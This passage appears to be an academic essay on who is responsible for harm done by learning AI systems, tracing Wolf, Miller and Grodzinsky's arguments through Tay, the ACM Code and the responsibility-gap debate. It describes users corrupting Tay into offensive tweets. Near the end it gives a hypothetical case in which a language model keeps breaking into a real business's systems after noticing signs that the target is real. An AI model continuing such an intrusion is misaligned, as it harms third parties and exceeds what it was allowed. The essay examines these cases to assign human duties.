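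The demand is so broad that, on their definition, a music service that adjusts its recommendations after every song would need a board's approval. A sensible rule would depend on how much harm a program could do. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, expected the law to give developers some duty to guard their systems against corruption by users. He reasoned that a program may pick up bad behavior from thousands of people, many of whom never meant to teach it anything, so tracing the source would be hard and punishing one person would often be unfair. He also expected regulation to be difficult, because AI developers need little visible equipment and may work far apart without consciously coordinating.

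The third imperative is exceptional openness and humility about what the developers don't know. A review board needs all the details of a system, above all a list of what nobody understands about it. Microsoft fell well short of this standard. New America notes that the company described Tay's training material only as "public data". This duty follows most directly from the argument about surprises, because a developer who defends herself by saying she knew the limits of her knowledge should be able to produce a record of them.

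Finally, the three ask for safeguards and testing beyond what developers use for other software, including more filtering and a longer wait before anyone outside the project is affected. In their conclusion, they add that the first release should be limited and that developers should warn the public about the software's vulnerabilities as well as advertise its benefits.

More testing is a strange remedy for a program that changes after the tests, as the three had argued in 2011. The other measures avoid that problem, because filtering the output or capping the number of users does not depend on predicting what the program will learn. The paper repeats the earlier advice that agents should be "boringly predictable", but it now emphasizes releasing self-modifying agents responsibly rather than avoiding them.

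### Could people have checked every tweet?

Wolf and colleagues call human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours, the minimum of professional behavior. They write that it would have kept all of Tay's offensive behavior from the public, and that the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded.

This can be true only if someone approves each tweet before it appears, because a person who just watches the account sees an insult when everyone else does. Tay sent 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 6,000 an hour. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, the job would have taken 17 people working without a break, or about 267 hours of work in all. Bursts of tweets could have waited in a queue, though this would have slowed the conversation. The expense would have been trivial for a company of Microsoft's size, and Microsoft could have reduced it further by letting fewer people talk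 to Tay.

"None" is still too strong. If 2,000 of the tweets were offensive and the reviewers caught 99 percent of them, 20 would get through. Some would be hard to recognize in isolation. Tay's answer "It was made up" looks harmless unless one knows that the question was whether the Holocaust had happened. Tay also talked to people privately, and Neff and Nagy mention that its attackers passed around screenshots of those conversations, so reviewers would have had to read Tay's private messages too. Blocking a tweet also hides what the program has learned without undoing it.

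Still, the calculation supports the paper's main point. Microsoft could have hired 17 people for a day without foreseeing this attack, and they would have stopped nearly all of the harm whether Tay had copied the tweets or learned them. But the precaution suits a trial much better than a finished product. XiaoIce had taken part in more than 10 billion conversations, and no company could have had people read them all.

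### Deception, and whether the software shares responsibility

The three also accused Microsoft of a mild deception, drawing on their paper from two years earlier. In *Developing automated deceptions and the impact on trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015) examined when a developer may build deception into software. They considered deception unacceptable by default, though benign or beneficial deceptions can be exceptions if the developer justifies each one. They feared that people "enchanted" by machines that seem human would make bad decisions.

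Tay's account identified it as a bot, but every tweet appeared with a picture of a young white woman, and the text disclosing what Tay was took some effort to find. The three called this an implicit deception. The deception can't have contributed much to the disaster, since Tay's profile tagline was "Microsoft's AI fam from the internet" and people set out to corrupt it because they knew it was a program.

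The passage that introduces the four imperatives is more puzzling. In it, Wolf and colleagues write that the smallest set of agents that share some responsibility is the developers, the learning software and its trainers. In 2008 they had named only people: designers, buyers, trainers and anyone who deploys an agent. Floridi himself does not extend responsibility to programs.

The new list is also hard to reconcile with a paper that appeared online a month after Tay's launch. In *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) discussed the publicity around an experiment in which a simulated robot tried to stop simulated humans from falling into a hole. They accepted that computers make decisions, in the sense of choosing between options, but argued that a decision is ethical only if it is part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise.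 They thought it misleading to suggest that this robot had made an ethical decision. Tay learned how people talk, which is not ethical expertise. If it could not make an ethical decision, it is difficult to see what its share of responsibility could consist of.

Perhaps the three meant only that the software contributed to the result, which is all that Floridi's way of judging actions requires. If so, the list takes nothing away from the developers' responsibility, because under The Rules nobody's responsibility shrinks when others become involved. But most people don't think about blame this way. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) examined 56 news stories about Tay and found that 40 percent held Twitter users responsible and only 17 percent Microsoft. A third of the stories described Tay as if it were a person or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed.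 When so many reporters already overlook the company, naming the program as another responsible party makes Microsoft's responsibility even easier to miss.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues avoided this by holding that everyone who interacted with Tay shared responsibility for its behavior, but that only Microsoft had to answer for it to the public. Users had to answer for what they themselves had typed. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, was blunter. She recommended that AI bots never be responsible, and praised Microsoft for accepting responsibility itself. She added that keeping it this way would take deliberate policy, along with leadership from powerful companies. Her position is closer to the 2008 paper than the 2017 list is.

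## 2018 to 2026: how the position fares in the debate on responsibility gaps

Bryson thought that keeping people responsible for AI would take deliberate policy. The Rules could not provide such a policy because no organization backed them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that can expel members who break its code of ethics, was better placed to provide one. In 2018 it replaced the code it had used since 1992. ACM (2018) lists Wolf and Miller among the seven members of the executive committee of the task force for the new code. Wolf also co-chaired the society's ethics committee, on which Grodzinsky served.

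### From self-changing systems to machine learning

Under Principle 2.5 of the new Code, computing professionals should evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly and take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they have to reassess them often. In two earlier drafts, which ACM (2017) published side by side, the same passage was about "self-changing systems", and professionals were not to deploy an unpredictable system unless they kept reassessing it. Between the drafts, the task force also replaced "as the system develops" with "as the system evolves in use", which makes it harder for a company to claim that it finished reassessing the risks before release.

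The change to "machine learning" matters because the final wording covers a neural net that its developers train, freeze and then release. Such a net does not change itself, but it may be just as hard to understand as a program that does, such as an elevator program that rewrites its own table. The sentence about unpredictable risks still covers the elevator program.

The task force had been reluctant to single out any technology, and its members explained in Communications of the ACM that they had turned down requests for special principles on AI because professionals could derive them from the general ones. For example, they thought Principle 2.5 already required people working in AI to analyze the possible effects of "self-mutating code". Wolf had worked on that subject since 2008, but the Code was written collectively and nobody can say which sentences are his.

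### Software in other people's hands

Wolf and his co-authors then turned to what other people do with a developer's software after its release. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019), in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, adapted a method of Floridi's that starts from an outcome and traces it back through everyone who contributed. Sometimes the trace should stop at ready-made software. If a criminal writes a harmful program, for example, nobody blames the makers of the compiler that turned his code into machine instructions. But if someone misuses a face recognition program, the trace should continue to the people who built it.

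The three named five features that help decide between these treatments: how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much its developers know about or control its future users, and whether its purpose is general or special. They considered AI that modifies its own code after release particularly risky, and traced Tay's tweets back to Microsoft's developers.

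Matthias thought that losing control over a machine removes responsibility for what it does, but they thought that developers bear more responsibility when they give up control over who uses their software. A professor who shows an attack program to a class of security students, and keeps it in the classroom, bears less responsibility for later attacks than one who posts it on an open website. The example doesn't refute Matthias, because control over users is different from control over what a program will do, but it is a clear case in which giving up control is itself the fault.

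In a 2020 follow-up, *On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility*, Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller tried the method on six recent articles about responsibility. They wrote that developers of a learning algorithm cannot claim to be absolved just because it can change after release, and that nobody should deploy software without being willing to take responsibility for its behavior after launch. They also proposed "software provenance", a record of who wrote each part of a system and when, so that automated tools could trace responsibility among a system's many contributors.

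The three continued to write together on related subjects. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2020) returned to the philosophy of trust in *Trust in Artificial Agents*, written for a Routledge handbook. Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller (2024) concluded in *Ethical Issues From Emerging AI Applications* that AI was continuing a worrying trend in computing of widening the gap between the more and the less powerful.

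Being willing to take responsibility can mean several things. A company may be willing to repair damage and pay for it while denying that it did anything wrong. Much of the dispute over responsibility gaps depends on which meaning people have in mind.

### Is it fair to hold someone responsible?

Robert Sparrow applied Matthias's argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, quotes Sparrow's reasoning about programmers. The more autonomous a weapon is, the more it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. At some point, Sparrow thought, they can no longer be held responsible for outcomes they could not control or foresee. He argued that neither the commanding officer nor the machine itself could justly bear the responsibility either. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical because nobody can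 justly be held responsible for what they do.

That conclusion creates a difficulty for the argument. If it is wrong to use a weapon whose actions nobody can answer for, then an officer who knowingly uses one has done something wrong. Sparrow could consistently reply that the officer is responsible for using the weapon but not for the particular deaths that follow. This reply resembles Matthias's concession that a manufacturer might be at fault for a missing warning. It would also leave Sparrow close to the 2011 paper in practice, since Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf wanted developers to avoid releasing agents whose behavior nobody could predict.

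Other writers have disputed that responsibility requires control. Johnson describes two such replies from 2008. Santoro and colleagues pointed out that people are already held responsible for things they could not control, as under strict liability, where a company may have to pay for damage even if it took every precaution. Nagenborg and colleagues argued that responsibility for dangerous products comes with being an engineer. Both replies show that someone can be held accountable for what a learning machine does. But strict liability is a poor guide to blame, because it is designed to make someone pay without proof of fault.

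Johnson objects that Matthias and Sparrow treat the gap as something technology will bring about by itself. She argued that machines nobody can understand or control will exist only if researchers build them, companies release them and the public accepts them. Even then, people would have to decide separately to let nobody be responsible for these machines, and they could decide otherwise. She and Merel Noorman drew out the practical consequences in Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), first published in 2014. They cite The Rules as an earlier attempt to make the allocation of responsibility clear. They recommend settling who is responsible for what early in a technology's development, because the design may later rule out some arrangements. For example, a recorder that stores what happened before a vehicle crashed makes it much easier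 to find out who was at fault.

Johnson and Noorman are right that a gap is not inevitable, but this doesn't resolve Matthias's complaint about justice. A company could decide that its youngest engineer will answer for every elevator accident. People would have chosen this arrangement, and somebody would be responsible, but it would be grossly unfair. Johnson's main reason for keeping humans responsible is that it puts pressure on developers to make their products safe. That is a good reason to assign duties and costs to them in advance, but it cannot show that a developer who performed all her duties deserves blame.

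The worry persists in discussions of automated decisions in civilian life. A 2023 post on the Blog of the APA considers holding accountable either the institution that uses such a system or its developers, and finds it difficult to make a clear case against any one party or to give each a percentage of the blame. Rule 2 makes the percentages unnecessary, but a critic would still have to identify something each party did wrong.

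### The concession of 2023

Trystan Goetze offered a way around this in *Mind the Gap* (2022). He compared programmers to parents whose child does something terrible, or citizens whose country does. Such parents and citizens may feel ashamed and think they have to account for what happened, even though they are not to blame. Goetze called this vicarious responsibility, and he called the tie behind it moral entanglement.

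Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2023), in *When AI Moves Downstream*, accepted part of this, but denied that vicarious responsibility is enough for every developer of a learning system. They argued that developers have a duty to anticipate problems carefully before release and to reduce the risks, and that those who neglect it are more directly accountable. Somebody who writes software to take over heart pacemakers without permission is culpable if another person uses it to kill. They also allowed that someone who contributes to openly available machine learning software that a stranger later uses harmfully might, depending on the details, be right to feel regret without being directly accountable for the harm.

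This is a substantial concession, because in 2008 the three had held the designer of a fully modifiable program strongly responsible for its behavior, without making that depend on how careful she had been. In 2023 they made the strength of her responsibility depend on whether she took reasonable care. They did not present this as a change of mind, and perhaps they had always assumed that a designer who releases such a program has been careless. Either way, the 2023 version is easier to defend, because they can accept most of what Matthias wanted for a designer who did everything one could ask, without excusing a careless one.

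### Blame, explanation and prevention

The 2023 paper ends with an example that helps separate the kinds of responsibility. In March 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a bug in an open source library had let a small percentage of ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI had released a fix, and Altman said that "we feel awful about this." Grodzinsky and colleagues read him as feeling awful but not responsible. That is a bit unfair, since he began by saying that "we had a significant issue". The library's developers may have been to blame for the bug, but OpenAI was still responsible for explaining the leak to its users and preventing another, because it had chosen the library and was running the service.

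Wolf's argument is strongest on the duty to prevent harm. This duty requires only that someone know a system is risky and have some means of making it safer, even if they can't foresee a particular event. For example, a developer who cannot predict what her elevator will learn can still cap the waiting time.

The argument also supports a duty to explain, even though neural nets are opaque. Johnson, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, describes accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to people who can ask questions and pass judgment. The developer therefore has to explain her own conduct. She may be unable to say why a net produced a certain sentence, but she can say what she tested, what she knew she did not understand, and why she released it. Software provenance and the record of unknowns called for in the 2017 paper would help her do this.

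Blame for a harm is harder to establish. The argument supports blaming the developer if she neglected one of her other duties and the harm was of a kind that the neglected precautions should have prevented. Wolf and his co-authors have given no good reason to blame developers in other cases, and it is not clear that they have needed one since 2023.

### Two developers, one accident

Even when a developer is at fault, it is unclear how much blame the harm itself adds. Suppose two developers release the same self-modifying elevator program after the same week of testing, and neither sets a maximum waiting time. In one building, the program adds a row that delays single calls from floor 34, and an executive misses her meeting. In the other, the pattern of calls happens never to favor such a row, and everyone gets to work on time. Both developers took the same risk with other people, so it is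 not obvious that the first deserves more blame.

Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck, after work by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. It arises when people judge someone for something that depended partly on circumstances outside her control. Wolf and colleagues discussed it in 2019 and concluded that moral luck is a factor, but "never an excuse" for failing to study the possible consequences of a project. So both developers were reckless, and neither can cite her luck, good or bad, to defend her release. But calling luck "a factor" leaves open how much it affects blame, or whether it does at all.

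Their method of tracing responsibility helps little here because it works backwards from an outcome, and nobody in the lucky developer's building missed a meeting. Someone who used only this method would never notice the developer's carelessness. The duties in the 2017 paper help more, because a review board could fault both releases before anyone entered either elevator.

The two developers differ in what they owe afterwards. Principle 1.2 of the ACM Code obliges those responsible for an unintended harm to undo or mitigate it as far as possible. The unlucky developer must therefore apologize to an executive and perhaps compensate them, while the lucky one only has to fix a program. This would be true even if both had been careful, and it may explain much of the feeling that the outcome matters. Someone who accepts this difference can still think the two equally blameworthy, or can hold that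 causing a harm is worse than risking it. Wolf's argument does not show which view is right.

### Models that have stopped learning

Many language models now in use have weights that were frozen before release. The text of a conversation influences what such a model writes next but does not change the program, so the model is not learning software as the 2017 paper defines it. It resembles the fixed table of 2008 more closely than the modifiable ones, but the resemblance is misleading because the table's designer knew what every row would do, while nobody can read a language model's behavior from its weights.

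As with any frozen net, a test result remains good but limited evidence about the program that users get. If developers test a million typical conversations and find no serious failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of such failures is below three in a million. A service that handles ten million such conversations a day could still have up to 30 serious failures in that time, and users will also try things that no tester thought of.

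In 2023 Grodzinsky and colleagues called AI inherently risky because it "changes as it acquires new information". They did not separate changing models from frozen ones, which do not change in use. Writing as Wolf and colleagues in 2020, they had given a better reason, tying risk to how predictable a program's behavior and outputs are. On that account a frozen language model can be risky too.

Language models raise a different problem because they are general-purpose. Under the 2019 framework, the makers of general-purpose software usually bear less responsibility for later uses, and few programs are more general than a model that can write both poems and code. Grodzinsky and colleagues acknowledged that someone could apply this reasoning to OpenAI's GPT models, but answered that developers choose the training data and that this choice can harm people who never use the model. Drawing on a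 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, they noted that the text used to train GPT-2, an early model, came mainly from American men aged 18 to 29. They described selecting data as "a sort of programming", even though it involves no specific commands.

This updates the table argument of 2008 rather well, because someone still picks the examples from which the program derives the troublesome row, even if nobody writes that row. The updated argument works best for broad tendencies, such as a bias against a group that the data leave out, because developers can look for these in advance. It gives less reason to blame developers for one strange answer among millions.

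The 2011 paper recommended that developers limit neural nets. In 2023, the three instead asked for curated and documented training data and more openness about how the models work. Principle 2.5 also suits current AI better than the 2011 advice, because it applies to machine learning in general and calls for continuing care rather than avoidance.

### A hypothetical break-in

In a hypothetical case, a company tests how well its frozen language model can break into computers. The company tells the model that its targets are simulated, but a technician has mistakenly connected the test to the internet, and the model breaks into a real business's systems. During the break-in, the model comes across signs that the business is real, but it continues.

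By Wolf's reasoning, the people who set up the test had a duty to make sure that the model could not reach anyone else's computers. As the developer, the company had a duty to find out how its model behaves when the evidence contradicts its instructions, and to limit the damage the model could do in the meantime. The company also owes an explanation to the business, which, like the truck driver in the Tesla crash, had not agreed to take part.

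There is also a reasonable case for blame. Anyone who instructs a program to break into computers can foresee that it may break into the wrong ones if it can reach them. Perhaps nobody could have predicted how the model would weigh the signs that its target was real, but cutting the connection would have prevented the accident either way. As with Tay's "repeat after me" function, an ordinary precaution would have been enough, even though the system is powerful and opaque.

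Under the 2023 version of the argument, the company would no longer necessarily be to blame if it had cut the connection and paid outside experts to check that it was cut, and the model still got out through a flaw that none of them could have found. The company would still have to stop the model, help the business repair its systems and explain what had happened.

In the first version of the story, some people would probably call the model reckless. People blame a reckless person because she knows about a risk and ignores it. The word may accurately describe what the model did, but anyone who uses it to decide who was at fault will overlook the people who connected the model to the internet, much as many reporters overlooked Microsoft when they wrote about Tay.

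A law could settle who pays for such accidents without settling who is to blame. If two companies ran the same test with the same care and only one company's model damaged somebody's systems, strict liability would make only that company pay. That would be a poor measure of their relative blame but a sensible way to assign the cost, which would otherwise fall on a victim who had no say in the test.
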